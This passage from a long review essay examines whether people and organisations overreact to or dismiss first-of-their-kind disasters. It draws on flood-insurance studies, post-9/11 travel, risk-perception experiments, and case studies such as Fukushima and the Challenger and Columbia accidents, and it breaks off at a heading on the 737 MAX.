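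Petkov and Ortega (2024), in *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, separated forced purchases from voluntary ones in New York City after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. They compared the official 100-year flood zone with a band of land extending 250 metres beyond it. The storm flooded 87 per cent of buildings in the zone and 32 per cent in the band. Before the storm there were about 76 policies per 100 buildings in neighbourhoods mostly inside the zone and 26 per 100 in neighbourhoods mostly inside the band. (Several households can share a building, so the share of insured households was lower.)

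Inside the zone, the number of insurance policies rose by almost half within a year and returned to normal in the fourth year. Between 50 and 70 per cent of the increase came from group policies that the government ties to disaster aid. These expired after three years, and most owners did not replace them with ordinary insurance, which was much more expensive.

In the band just outside the zone, the number of policies rose by about 17 per 100 buildings in 2013 and was still at that level in 2021, when the data end. No law required these owners to buy insurance. The increase was largest where more buildings had flooded, and nearly all of it came from a cheap policy for homes outside the zone with at most one earlier flood. Petkov and Ortega conclude that people whose homes flooded, perhaps for the first time, raised their estimate of the risk and kept it high. They published the same finding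 in a journal the next year (Petkov and Ortega, 2025, in *Learning from experience*).

This is the best evidence that surprise produces a different response, and it partly supports the conjecture. Owners outside the zone had less reason to expect a flood, and their reaction lasted far longer. It does not look like overreaction, because about a third of the buildings in the band had just flooded, and Petkov and Ortega judge that owners there had been underinsured before the storm. Price could instead explain why the reaction lasted, because the cheap policy, at around $400 a year, remained available outside the zone while people inside it lost theirs. New flood maps also came out in 2013, and although two tests found no sign that these drove the purchases, Petkov and Ortega do not consider the tests conclusive. The evidence also comes from only one storm in one city. The government has since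 introduced a pricing system under which the cheap policies are no longer widely available, so owners who have stayed insured for a decade may now face a different choice.

People's beliefs about risk can also change more slowly than one might infer from sales figures. Hopkins and Hyde (2026), in *How do risk perceptions change with new information?*, surveyed people in flood-prone American counties and describe a delay in how they update their beliefs. Someone who appears to dismiss a flood in the first few months may only be slow to change their mind.

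### Households that never prepare

In the 1970s, Howard Kunreuther found that people in hazardous parts of California often went without insurance even when it was subsidised. Later disasters showed the same pattern. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues cite figures showing that when a flood struck northern Vermont in 1998, 84 per cent of the affected homeowners in flood-prone areas had no flood insurance, although the law required 45 per cent of those uninsured owners to have it. When Katrina hit Louisiana, the share of homeowners with insurance ranged from 58 per cent in one affected parish to 7 per cent in another. A news item from the research centre CEDM reports that at the time of Sandy, fewer than 30 per cent of homes had cover in most postal districts along the New York coast. More recently, Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that over two-thirds of American properties exposed to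 floods have no insurance.

These counts were mostly taken when a disaster struck, so they show that people had not prepared, but not how they had responded to an earlier flood. Some counties in Ohio, Minnesota and Iowa provide somewhat better evidence of that. They had at least eight damaging floods between 2000 and 2008, yet fewer than 1 in 100 homes there had flood insurance in 2008. Residents probably went without it because they did not expect the water to reach their own homes, counted on government aid, or could not afford the premium, rather than because they thought each flood was the last. Premiums for most homes were also 30 to 40 per cent above the expected damage, so some owners had good financial reasons to decline.

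Other forms of protection also sell best right after a disaster. Arkansas paid homeowners a rebate for building tornado shelters, and *Extreme Weather* examines who used it between 2006 and 2010. Investment in shelters rose by a relatively large amount after a tornado, but only briefly and mostly in the surrounding area. Builders could not always keep up with peak demand, so some homeowners may have lost interest before they could get a shelter. Once built, a shelter still offers protection after the owner stops worrying, whereas insurance has to be renewed.

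### Terrorism and other people's hurricanes

The attacks of 11 September 2001 were closer to a virgin risk than any of these floods, since most Americans had never contemplated an attack on that scale. Many people avoided flying afterwards. Driving the same distance is more dangerous, so the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer looked for extra road deaths. In 2004 he estimated about 350 in the last three months of 2001, and in 2006 he estimated about 1,500 in the 12 months after the attacks. The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon, who controlled for weather and other influences on accidents, estimated a total of up to 2,300.

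All of these figures depend on an estimate of how many people would have died on the roads if the attacks had not happened. Researchers also dispute the cause. Jenny Su and colleagues found that the rise in deaths was concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks, and that more drivers in fatal crashes there had been using alcohol or drugs. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse. Some travellers may have switched to driving because new security checks made short flights slower, not because they overestimated the risk of a hijacking. But if fear caused much of the extra driving, many people took on a greater danger to avoid a smaller one. The effect weakened as people went back to flying.

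Asking people about such fears does not settle whether they overreacted. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser surveyed law students after the attacks, and about 40 per cent said they now thought their personal risk was lower than they had believed before the attacks. In a later survey of business and other professional students, over two-thirds said the same. Kousky and colleagues think that these students misremembered. If so, researchers studying overreaction need estimates that people gave before the event, and nobody has these for a virgin risk.

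Olivier Dessaint and Adrien Matray avoided this difficulty in a 2017 paper that compared firms just outside a hurricane's disaster area with firms farther away. Managers of the nearby firms held more cash afterwards and mentioned hurricanes more often in their financial reports, although the danger to their own firms had not increased. The extra cash was costly for shareholders, and managers gradually reduced it. Holding it could have been sensible if the damage nearby threatened local customers and suppliers, but Dessaint and Matray found only weak evidence of that. This is the clearest case of overreaction here because managers changed their behaviour while the risk stayed the same. But hurricanes are a well-known hazard, so people can overreact to a disaster even when it is not new.

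### Which description fits individuals

Among people who respond to a disaster, the response usually fades over time. This happened with flood insurance across the United States, tornado shelters in Arkansas, the avoidance of flying after 2001 and the cash that managers held after hurricanes. Some of the decline in flood insurance comes from rules and prices rather than fading concern. The main exception is New York homeowners just outside the official flood zone, who stayed insured for at least nine years. If they did so because the flood surprised them, people may remember the lesson of a flood longer when they thought it could not reach them than when they lived in a place already marked as dangerous.

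People plausibly overreacted in how they travelled after 11 September, and there is good evidence that managers near hurricanes overreacted too. The case for overreaction to floods is weak. Homeowners responded to a single flood more strongly than the full historical record would justify, but most of them already had too little insurance, so changing their beliefs too much may have brought some of them closer to a sensible level of protection.

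Dismissal is the most common response if it means only that households did not prepare. Gallagher's 9 per cent rise in insurance take-up is an average across communities where most homes were uninsured both before the flood and when take-up peaked afterwards. There is much less evidence that these households considered the flood a one-off, because the insurance records do not include people's beliefs.

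## Why might people conclude that it will not happen again?

Psychologists and economists have proposed several reasons why someone might think a disaster will not recur. They have tested most of these in experiments where participants face the same gamble many times and are often told the odds. A first-of-its-kind incident has no history or stated odds, so whether an explanation applies to it depends on whether the explanation requires people to already have some idea of the risk.

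### The gambler's fallacy and availability

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that an independent event is less likely because it has just happened. The economist Matthew Rabin modelled it with an urn. Suppose that a river floods once a century on average, and that a resident thinks of each year as a draw from an urn with 100 tickets, one of them a flood. The chance of a flood is the same every year, as if each ticket went back into the urn after being drawn. But the resident reasons as if the tickets stayed out, so after a flood she thinks no flood tickets are left and feels safe until the urn is refilled.

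People can commit the gambler's fallacy about an incident only if they already have a rate in mind for it. Someone who has never thought about cars crashing into living rooms has no expected number of crashes, and so no reason to think that one crash has used it up. The fallacy therefore explains why people see an incident as a one-off better for familiar hazards than for new ones.

Availability, by contrast, makes a recurrence seem more likely. People judge an event more probable when examples come to mind easily, as a recent disaster does. Kousky and colleagues add that the first occurrence of a risk makes examples much easier to recall, while the third has hardly any effect. This is one of their reasons for expecting people to overreact to virgin risks.

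Papon (2008), in *The Effect of Pre-commitment and Past-Experience on Insurance Choices*, points out that after a loss, availability should lead people to buy more insurance, while the gambler's fallacy should lead them to cancel it. He tested these predictions on 64 students in Le Mans over 12 rounds, divided into blocks of four. In each round, a student received €100 and had a 4 per cent chance of losing all of it. Full insurance cost €6, which was 50 per cent more than the expected loss of €4. Students who had suffered a loss in an earlier block bought more insurance. For students without such a loss, the odds of choosing a lower level of cover were about 3.6 times as high. A loss in the latest block had no significant effect.

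Neither availability nor the gambler's fallacy predicts this. Under availability, the recent loss should have mattered most, and under the gambler's fallacy, it should have reduced insurance. Questionnaire answers suggest that some students bought more insurance straight after a loss, while others thought the risk was growing as rounds passed without one, so the two tendencies may have cancelled out. The data are also limited, because at a 4 per cent chance of loss per round, 64 students playing 12 rounds would suffer only about 31 losses between them.

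In *Insurance Decision-Making for Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2015) ran a much larger test. They asked adults in Florida to imagine owning a $100,000 house for ten rounds, with a 4 per cent chance in each round of a hurricane that would cost them $50,000. They told participants that this chance never changed. Of the 1,346 people free to choose whether to insure, about a third had a hurricane in round 2, a third in round 8, and a third had none.

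Few insured people dropped their cover after a hurricane, which is evidence against the idea that people believed a hurricane would not strike twice. After round 8, 4.0 per cent of insured people who had just had a hurricane dropped their cover, against 3.7 per cent of those who had not. Uninsured people were more likely to buy cover after a hurricane, as availability predicts, but most stayed uninsured.

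| Uninsured participants | Bought insurance after a hurricane | Bought insurance after no hurricane |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2, everyone | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| Round 8, everyone | 37.0% | 22.2% |
| Round 8, never insured before | 12.1% | 4.5% |
| Round 8, insured at some earlier point | 57.5% | 37.2% |

The effect was not consistent even within this experiment. The difference in round 2 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), while the difference in round 8 is harder to explain that way (p = 0.02). Of the 33 people who had gone without insurance from the start and had a hurricane in round 8, only 4 then bought any.

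Kunreuther and Pauly think that regret explains the purchases better than a change of belief. After each round, they asked participants to rate how they felt about their decision from 1 (very unhappy) to 5 (very glad). Uninsured people averaged about 2 after a hurricane and 4.3 otherwise. Among those who had a hurricane in round 8, the unhappiest were the most likely to buy insurance, and once the analysis accounted for feelings, having had a hurricane did not further predict who bought it. The Wharton Risk Center's *Insuring against catastrophic risks* (2023) describes a related study of 1,041 Dutch homeowners, in which people who worried more about floods, and who expected to regret being uninsured, wanted more insurance when the probability of a flood was low. So a household may prepare after a disaster without having decided that another is likely, or may fail to prepare because it does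 not feel bad about having been unprepared.

The gambler's fallacy does appear under some conditions. Jaspersen and Aseervatham (2017), in *The Influence of Affect on Heuristic Thinking in Insurance Demand*, had 272 people make 20 insurance choices in a row. After a loss, they saw more of the fallacy among people they had put in a joyful mood and among people who felt attached to the item they were insuring. Sadness had no effect. The attachment result is more relevant to disasters, since many victims are attached to their homes and few are joyful.

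*Gambler's Fallacy Biases Sequential Decision-Making* tests for the fallacy outside the laboratory, using records of 9.2 million taxi trips. After a customer cancelled a booking, the driver was more likely to take another booking next than to look for a passenger on the street, as if two cancellations in a row were improbable. But drivers often deal with cancellations and know roughly how common they are, so the fallacy should be easiest to find in this kind of setting.

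*The Gamblers and Hot Hand Fallacies*, by Rabin and Vayanos, shows mathematically that when events really do tend to come in runs, believers in the fallacy typically react too little to a short run and too much to a longer one. A single disaster is the shortest possible run, so if people did reason this way about disasters, the model implies that they would underreact to the first and overreact after several, the reverse of what Kousky and her co-authors conjecture. But the model also assumes that people start with a view about how often the event happens.

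People's statements after real disasters mostly count against the gambler's fallacy as an explanation. Papon cites a study by Howard Kunreuther in which about 34 per cent of uninsured Californian homeowners thought earthquake insurance was unnecessary before the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989. A year after the earthquake, only about 5 per cent did, although just 11 per cent of uninsured households had decided to buy it. Terry College of Business' *Study of insurance demand finds errant behavior after disasters* opens with the saying that lightning never strikes the same place twice, but describes a rise and decline in cover like the one Gallagher found.

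### Learning from a handful of cases

People who learn about a risk from experience tend to choose as if rare events were even rarer than they are. In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, Hertwig and Wulff (2021) give the example of choosing between a certain loss of 3 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Most people who read these numbers accept the certain loss, but most who have to learn the outcomes by pressing two unmarked buttons prefer the gamble, although its average loss is slightly larger. Across many such experiments, choices consistent with underweighting events of 5 per cent probability or less were 13.3 percentage points more common when people learned from experience than when they read a description.

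One reason is that people rely on small samples. Suppose somebody remembers only her last five presses of the risky button. There is a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that none of them produced a loss, so the button seems safe and she presses it again. If one of the five did, the average loss appears to be 6.4 a press and she avoids the button. This crude rule predicts that people will gamble 59 per cent of the time. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (2009) reports an experiment by Greg Barron and Ido Erev in which people gambled 60 per cent of the time. The rule is less accurate when the losses become gains. It then predicts that people will gamble 41 per cent of the time, but they did so 28 per cent of the time.

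People who judge risk from a small sample of recent experience should overreact to a first disaster and then lose their concern. Someone who considers only the last five years would see a once-in-a-century flood as a one-in-five risk just after it happens, and as no risk after five years without another. Flood insurance sales in Gallagher's data roughly followed this pattern, although the decline took longer. Reliance on small samples also explains why people seldom prepare before the first disaster, since their samples contain no disasters until then.

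People can overestimate a risk when asked about it and still give it too little weight in their choices. In one survey, Americans put the chance that a smoker would develop lung cancer at 38 per cent on average, when the real figure was between 6 and 13 per cent. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* also includes a field study of reactions to suicide bombings. Immediately after a bombing, people thought the risk had gone down, as the gambler's fallacy predicts, but they behaved more cautiously. If the same is true of other disasters, someone can judge an incident unlikely to recur and still prepare for another one. However, the people in the study were reacting to a type of attack they already knew about.

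Ori Plonsky, Kinneret Teodorescu and Ido Erev (2015), in *Reliance on Small Samples, the Wavy Recency Effect, and Similarity-Based Learning*, suggest that people draw on past occasions that resemble the present one, rather than the latest ones. Somebody who has just suffered a rare loss recalls that earlier losses were almost never followed at once by another, so she relaxes. After several uneventful rounds, her situation resembles the run-up to the last loss, and she becomes more careful. Plonsky and his co-authors call this fall and later rise in caution wavy recency, and they found it in data from earlier experiments on repeated choice. Papon's students may have been doing something similar when they insured more some time after a loss but not straight after it, though 31 or so losses are too few to tell.

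Wavy recency is the best candidate among these mechanisms for explaining an immediate drop in concern, but it does not readily apply to first events. A person who has just been through the first loss has no earlier aftermath to recall. She would have to recall the aftermath of some other kind of event, and whether she finds a reassuring one depends on which events she treats as comparable.

### Disasters that almost happened

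People can use near misses to judge the risk of a disaster even when none of that kind has occurred. Suppose a hurricane heads for a town and, by luck alone, turns away in the last hour. A resident can see this as a disaster that almost happened, which suggests the town is vulnerable, or as one the town got through, which suggests it is safe.

Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people are usually reassured by near misses. In hypothetical decisions about flood insurance, participants who had information about earlier near misses were less likely to buy it, whether they were members of the general public or people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters. In a second study, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane. The researchers varied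 the stated probability of damage, and near misses still made people less cautious.

The three published further experiments the next year in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, on hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. Participants who saw a near miss as a disaster that had not occurred took more risk afterwards. But when the description made them see it as a disaster that had almost occurred, this effect disappeared and they took more precautions. The decisions were hypothetical and concerned known types of hazard. But the mechanism does not depend on knowing how often disasters happen, so it could well apply to a new technology that has had several near misses.

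Evidence from real near misses is more limited and does not show the same pattern. Lin (2020), in *Feeling Is Believing?*, studied minor earthquakes that people felt but that caused them no loss. Demand for earthquake insurance rose slightly and temporarily in areas that had one moderate shaking or several light ones. Internet searches about insurance also rose, but searches about strengthening buildings did not. Lin attributes the rise partly to availability. People may have reacted to the earthquakes as warnings because it is hard to see rattling windows as proof that a house is safe.

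Near misses matter in assessing a first-of-its-kind incident mainly because of how people interpreted them before the incident. If operators took three earlier near misses as evidence that their safeguards worked, the incident should lead them to reinterpret those near misses as evidence of danger. Operators who do not reconsider them will treat the incident as a single bad outcome after a good record.

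### What people remember having believed

Recollection bias is the tendency to remember one's earlier estimate of a risk as higher than it was. The main evidence comes from two surveys of Viscusi and Zeckhauser's students, many of whom recalled their estimate of their personal risk from terrorism as higher before 11 September 2001 than it was afterwards. This is the only explanation here whose main evidence concerns an event that most respondents had never contemplated.

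Kousky and colleagues doubt these memories because most Americans would have put the risk close to zero beforehand, and better security afterwards could hardly have pushed it lower. They suggest that the students may have been justifying themselves, reducing the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, or misremembering. A few may really have been more worried before, perhaps because of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing.

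Hindsight bias is closely related and has better experimental support, because researchers can control who knows the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people passages about Gurkha raids on the British in the early 1800s. He told some of them how the conflict had ended and asked everyone how probable each possible ending had been. People who knew the real ending gave it a much higher probability than people who did not. They can also be unaware that knowing the ending has changed what they think they would have predicted.

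Either bias could lead to complacency if people act on how they think their estimate of a risk has changed. Suppose a woman put some annual risk at 1 in a million before an attack and puts it at 1 in 10,000 afterwards. If she remembers the old figure as 1 in 5,000, she will say she is less worried than she used to be, and she may see no reason to change her plans. But her current estimate is still a hundred times what it was, and if she uses it to decide whether to travel, her false memory will not affect her decision.

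The surveys are therefore weaker evidence of dismissal than they first appear. Many people did not feel they had learned anything alarming, but the surveys do not show that they underestimated the risk of another attack or took fewer precautions. The bias is probably more harmful when somebody has to decide how much to learn from the event. A manager who believes he always knew about a danger will not ask why his safety model missed it.

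### A safe record before the warning

People often hear about a danger only after living with it for years without harm. Researchers had good evidence about people who read the odds and about people who learn from experience, but *Toward a general theoretical framework for judgment and decision-making* points out that neither body of work predicts what someone with both kinds of information will do. Under Bayes' rule, a warning and fifty safe days justify the same estimate whichever comes first.

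Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact*, tested whether it matters if a warning comes before or after experience. Participants chose 100 times between two buttons. One always paid $0.10, and the other usually paid $0.13 but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of costing them $15. Half of the participants got a warning about the $15 loss before they began. The rest got it after 50 choices, along with a statement that it had been true from the start.

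Everyone had the same information during the last 50 choices, but the people who had received the late warning chose the risky button 19 per cent more often. The result from this first experiment is shaky because it came from 58 people, after the researchers had excluded four who suffered the loss, and its p-value (p < 0.10) falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Barron and colleagues ran four more experiments and concluded that people give an early warning more weight because it comes first, and that it starts them off with safer choices, which then become a habit.

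The risky button paid about $0.115 on average, more than the safe one, so choosing it was not a costly mistake for the late-warned participants. The experiment shows that order affects behaviour, but not which group behaved better.

Prescription records suggest a similar pattern where the stakes are higher. In 1995 the American drug regulator ordered its strongest warning for cisapride, a stomach drug, after reports of 61 incidents, including four deaths. Use then fell by 17 per cent among new patients but rose by 2 per cent among existing ones. Barron and his co-authors call such examples only suggestive, because existing patients may differ from new ones. Someone who has taken a drug for a year without trouble also has some evidence that her body tolerates it. Even so, this case resembles a first-of-its-kind incident more closely than a two-button gamble does, because many of the patients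 were hearing of the danger for the first time.

A long safe record may also explain why people stay calm despite repeated alarms. Hertwig and Wulff quote a visitor to Seoul whose phone alerted him to a North Korean missile launch, and who found the hotel guests carrying on with breakfast. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020. Hertwig and Wulff think most South Koreans have concluded from experience that the tests do not lead to an attack.

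If experience without accidents makes people take warnings less seriously, then an accident that happens to somebody else will least affect people with the longest safe records, and newcomers will probably respond to it more. This explanation does not apply to the people who had the accident, because their safe record has ended.

### Small probabilities treated as zero

Some people accept that a disaster could recur but consider the chance too small to think about. Kunreuther and Useem, two Wharton professors who interviewed managers and directors at more than 100 large American companies, write that decision-makers often see potential catastrophes as falling below their "threshold level of concern". A person with a threshold of 1 per cent a year treats every smaller risk as zero. With that threshold, the plant managers in the earlier example, who correctly raised their estimate from 0.011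 to 0.9 per cent a year after a disaster, would still do nothing, though they would act on an estimate of 1.1 per cent.

A threshold could account for both dismissal and overreaction, because it makes the response to a first disaster all-or-nothing. Kousky and colleagues explain the overreaction by the special importance people give to the difference between no risk and some risk. Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet from a six-chamber revolver than to remove one of two, although each removal lowers the chance of death by one-sixth. Similarly, a rise in risk from 0 to 0.1 per cent seems large, while a rise from 5 to 5.1 per cent seems negligible. A new disaster could therefore cause great alarm if it takes a risk from unthinkable to possible, but none if it leaves people thinking "possible, but very unlikely".

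In Papon's experiment, most students bought either full insurance or none. He suggests that those who bought none thought the loss could not happen to them. But the insurance cost 50 per cent more than the expected loss, so students who did not mind risk had a good reason to decline it. Kunreuther and Pauly provide a cleaner test, because they offered some participants insurance at $1,600 a round against an expected loss of $2,000. Even then, 7.5 per cent went without it in all ten rounds. Ignoring risks below some threshold of probability would explain this, but so would a taste for gambling, and the group is small.

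Studies of real flood risk conflict. *Kahneman's Insights for Climate Risks*, a review of research on how people judge climate risks, cites a Dutch study in which people gave too little weight to very small flood probabilities, as if they ignored risks below some threshold. It also cites a Swiss study in which people generally gave flood probabilities too much weight. The results may differ because floods are rarer in the Dutch case. All of this research concerns hazards that people already knew about, and often they had been told the probabilities.

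The usual remedy is to state the risk over a longer period. A disaster with a 1 per cent chance each year has a chance of about 26 per cent over 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰), which is above almost anybody's threshold. Kunreuther and Useem recommend that companies use a 25-year period, over which the chance is greater than 1 in 5, but they report no test of this advice.

Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, tested whether the effect of stating a probability over a longer period wears off. They were concerned that people who make the same decision repeatedly and see the results may start to ignore the odds they have read. In their experiments, the longer period continued to increase protection under these conditions.

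Papon tried to lengthen people's view in a different way, by making half of his students choose their insurance for four rounds at a time. Average cover rose from 46 to 65 per cent. These students also learned about losses only once every four rounds, so it is unclear whether they insured more because they were considering a longer period or because they had fewer uneventful results to reassure them. Longer commitments may also help because people tend to repeat their earlier choice, as Dudek, Ulm and Noy found in experiments on multi-year disaster insurance. Subsidies did little to increase purchases in those experiments.

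Calculating the chance of a recurrence over 30 years does not settle whether to buy protection, because the cost of protection accumulates over those years too. The result also depends on the yearly chance used. A manager who believes that an accident had peculiar causes, and puts the chance of another at 1 in 100,000 a year, will get a chance of only 0.03 per cent over 30 years. Considering a longer period can change the minds of people who accept that the accident could recur and have stopped paying attention to it, but it does little to persuade those who think the accident was a one-off.

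## How do organisations explain a disaster as a special case?

After an accident, an organisation usually has to explain what went wrong, and its explanation affects whether anyone else prepares. Investigators find out which part failed, who was on duty and which rule somebody broke, because engineers need those details to make repairs. But each detail also distinguishes the accident from conditions at other sites. The organisation can therefore explain a general danger, such as "maintenance on these machines can start a fire", as a local fault, such as "a crew abroad used the wrong procedure", even if everything in the investigators' report is true. Managers at other sites may then see nothing they need to change.

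### A fire in a clean room

People can dismiss another group's accident by dwelling on how its circumstances differ from their own. Cook and Woods call this "distancing through differencing", and their paper of that name describes a case at a large factory that made high-technology products.

The fire started in the factory's clean room, a space kept almost free of dust, during maintenance on a processing machine. Safety systems detected it and automatically put it out by cutting off the flow of chemicals to the machine. People at the factory already knew about a similar fire overseas. According to Woods, Dekker and colleagues, they regarded that fire as irrelevant until they had one of their own, when it suddenly seemed very important.

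Managers, safety officers and workers had all focused on differences, some real and some imagined, between the overseas site and theirs in the place, the people, the organisation and the circumstances. The same thing then happened inside the factory, where workers who used the same area on a different shift attributed the local fire to the poorer skills of those on shift when it happened.

Because of this, the staff did not learn from the overseas fire that maintenance on their own machines could also cause a fire. They could have inspected the machines and reviewed the maintenance procedure at little cost. The workers on the other shift had even less reason to feel safe, since they handled the same equipment and chemicals as the colleagues they blamed.

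By almost any standard this was a well-run organisation, so incompetence does not explain the failure to learn. But a single case, chosen to illustrate the point, cannot show how often staff dismiss other people's accidents. *Learning from organizational incidents* (Huber et al., 2009) reports a related problem at a chemical company with almost no recent incidents, where lessons did not spread beyond small production units. If 20 units each learn only from their own accidents, the company can have the same accident 20 times, each time as the first of its kind for the people involved.

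### Large failures and small ones

Managers can also explain away business failures. In *Learning From Failures*, Starbuck and Baumard (2005) studied 14 failures at one very large telecommunications company and found that its managers had learned little from them. The managers attributed the large failures mainly to outside causes peculiar to each case, and took the small ones as proof that it was foolish to depart from the company's core beliefs.

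Neither kind of explanation gave the managers a reason to question those beliefs. For example, if the company believes it should own every network it uses, managers can blame a currency crisis when it loses a fortune on a network abroad. When a small venture that rents its network fails, they can say it should have owned one. A large loss has more unusual circumstances for managers to blame, though it might also be expected to teach more because more people notice it.

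The study covers commercial failures at one company, and some of the large ones may have had unusual outside causes. It is better evidence that managers' explanations protected their beliefs than that any particular explanation was wrong.

### Situational and fundamental surprise

The Israeli researcher Zvi Lanir distinguished between situational and fundamental surprises while studying Israel's failure to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973. A situational surprise is an event that people didn't expect at that moment but that fits what they already believe. A fundamental surprise shows that some of their basic beliefs, often about themselves, are wrong. The distinction helps to explain what people miss when they reduce a general warning to a local fault.

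Lanir illustrated the difference between situational and fundamental surprise with a story about the dictionary-maker Noah Webster, who came home early and found his wife in the arms of a servant. She said he had surprised her, and he replied that she had astonished him. Her surprise was situational, because she knew about the affair and had only misjudged when he would be back, so a warning would have prevented it. His was fundamental, because he had to change his view of his marriage and would not have known beforehand what to watch for.

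A manager at an industrial plant who knows that pumps sometimes fail has a situational surprise when one fails unexpectedly. He has a fundamental surprise if he then discovers that the backup pump runs off the same power line, so the plant never really had a backup. He could deal with the first problem by replacing the pump, but the second should make him ask what else in the plant is less independent than he thought.

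People risk treating a fundamental surprise as a situational one, because a broken part is easier to find and fix than a false belief. Even a correct early explanation can lead investigators to stop too soon. *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, a case study of an incident that contained both kinds, found that the story of a failed component developed first, which hindered deeper learning.

As with virgin risks, whether a surprise is fundamental depends on who is surprised. Experts had repeatedly warned of the earthquake danger around Fukushima before 2011, so the disaster contradicted their beliefs much less than those of the people who had approved the plant.

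### How experts defended nuclear risk estimates

In *Disowning Fukushima*, Downer (2013) asks why official estimates of reactor safety remained credible after three reactors melted down. Earlier attempts to work out how often accidents recur had shown that they were more frequent than such estimates implied. He identifies four arguments that kept the estimates credible and thinks each contains some truth.

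Downer uses the term "interpretive defence" for the claim that the risk estimates had not failed. Engineers design a plant to survive a stated set of conditions, known as its design basis, and the tsunami at Fukushima was higher than the design basis. The American Nuclear Society suggested that the plant's performance could even count as a "success", given the scale of the natural disaster. Downer accepts that this excuses many of the people who designed and built the plant, who could only work to the specifications they were given. It does not excuse the risk assessment, because choosing a realistic design basis is part of assessing the risk.

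People who use the relevance defence accept that the assessment failed but deny that its failure casts doubt on other assessments. For example, commentators pointed to Fukushima's old reactors and to lax regulation in Japan. Downer replies that an American company had designed the reactors, that 23 American plants still used the same design, and that regulators had periodically reassessed the design with newer methods and declared it safe. Japan also had an excellent reputation for managing complex engineering until the accident.

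Nuclear officials have treated accidents as particular to one reactor design or country. Three years before the Chernobyl accident, the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote that Chernobyl's reactor design made a meltdown like Three Mile Island's "practically impossible". After Chernobyl, many Western officials called it a Soviet accident rather than a nuclear one.

According to the compliance defence, the estimates would have been right if people had followed the rules. Downer takes this defence more seriously because there was good evidence of wrongdoing at Fukushima. The press reported, for example, that the plant's operator had covered up breaches of regulations for years. He answers that people break rules everywhere and no set of rules covers every situation, so a realistic estimate has to allow for both. Rule-breaking, like a possible flaw in a safety report,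 matters most when the official estimate is very small, because even unlikely misconduct can then add more risk than everything the engineers counted.

Finally, in the redemption defence, organisations admit that the estimates were flawed but say that experts have since corrected them. After Fukushima, European and American regulators reviewed their own plants. The American regulator found that it had not adequately weighed threats to emergency generators in its assessments, and began to revise its treatment of floods. But Downer doubts that the reviews led to many substantial corrections. When the regulator licensed two new reactors in Georgia in 2012, it did not require the builders to adopt the changes from its Fukushima review, and its chairman voted against the licences for that reason.

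Even a thorough correction mostly addresses the kind of failure that has just happened. A better tsunami model, for example, would not protect the Oconee plant in South Carolina if a dam upstream failed. Downer cites an official who had led a study of flood risks for the American regulator. The official claimed that the dam's failure would almost certainly cause a meltdown at the plant, and that it was hundreds of times more probable than the tsunami that struck Japan.

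Downer's evidence consists of selected statements, so it shows that these arguments were available and influential but not how many experts believed them. He objects that experts cannot show their revised assessments to be free of error. This is a demanding standard, since an estimate with errors can still be useful, and he agrees that assessments improve with experience. His better objection is that making them reliable would take too many accidents. Aircraft became reliable through lessons from thousands of accidents over billions of flights, and nobody would accept thousands of meltdowns.

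Few of the people he quotes claimed that there would never be another meltdown. They argued that one was very unlikely. But officials had treated the low probability as a reason not to plan. When the power failed at Fukushima, workers borrowed torches from nearby homes to read the gauges, and the emergency plans did not mention cooling the reactors with seawater. The United States had guidelines for severe accidents, but training in them was voluntary. Even after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, officials in Japan and the United States were not convinced that they needed to prepare thoroughly for a meltdown.

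### From Challenger to Columbia

NASA's response to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows that an organisation can take an accident seriously and still learn too narrow a lesson. Challenger broke apart in January 1986, 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because rubber seals called O-rings failed in cold weather. NASA stopped flying shuttles for 32 months, redesigned the joint, replaced managers and set up a new safety office.

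After 87 more successful missions, Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth in February 2003, again killing seven people. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The technical cause had almost nothing to do with the O-ring failure that destroyed Challenger.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote a book about the Challenger launch and later worked on the official investigation of Columbia, argued that the two accidents had the same organisational causes. Before 1986, engineers found damaged O-rings after several flights. The design did not allow for such damage, but each time they analysed it, judged it acceptable and cleared the next launch. Every safe return made the damage seem more normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. Foam had also come off the tank and damaged shuttles on many flights, and NASA staff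 had come to think of it mainly as a maintenance problem.

Other habits had also survived. Managers were under pressure to keep to a launch schedule, and concerns lost force as engineers passed them up the hierarchy. Worried engineers had to show that a flight was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

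Whether Columbia was the first accident of its kind therefore depends on how Challenger is described. Columbia was a new kind of accident if Challenger was a case of rubber seals failing in the cold, but the second of its kind if Challenger was a case of people getting used to damage because the shuttle kept coming back. Experiments on near misses by Robin Dillon and her co-authors fit the second, broader description, because participants took more risks when earlier near misses had ended well.

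The broader lesson is also harder to apply, because NASA's engineers knew of a very large number of defects, most of which never hurt anybody, and the dangerous one is much easier to pick out after an accident than before. The narrow repair worked, since the redesigned joint never destroyed another shuttle, so NASA had good reason to treat the O-rings as a particular fault. Its mistake was to leave the way it judged other known defects largely unchanged.

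### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

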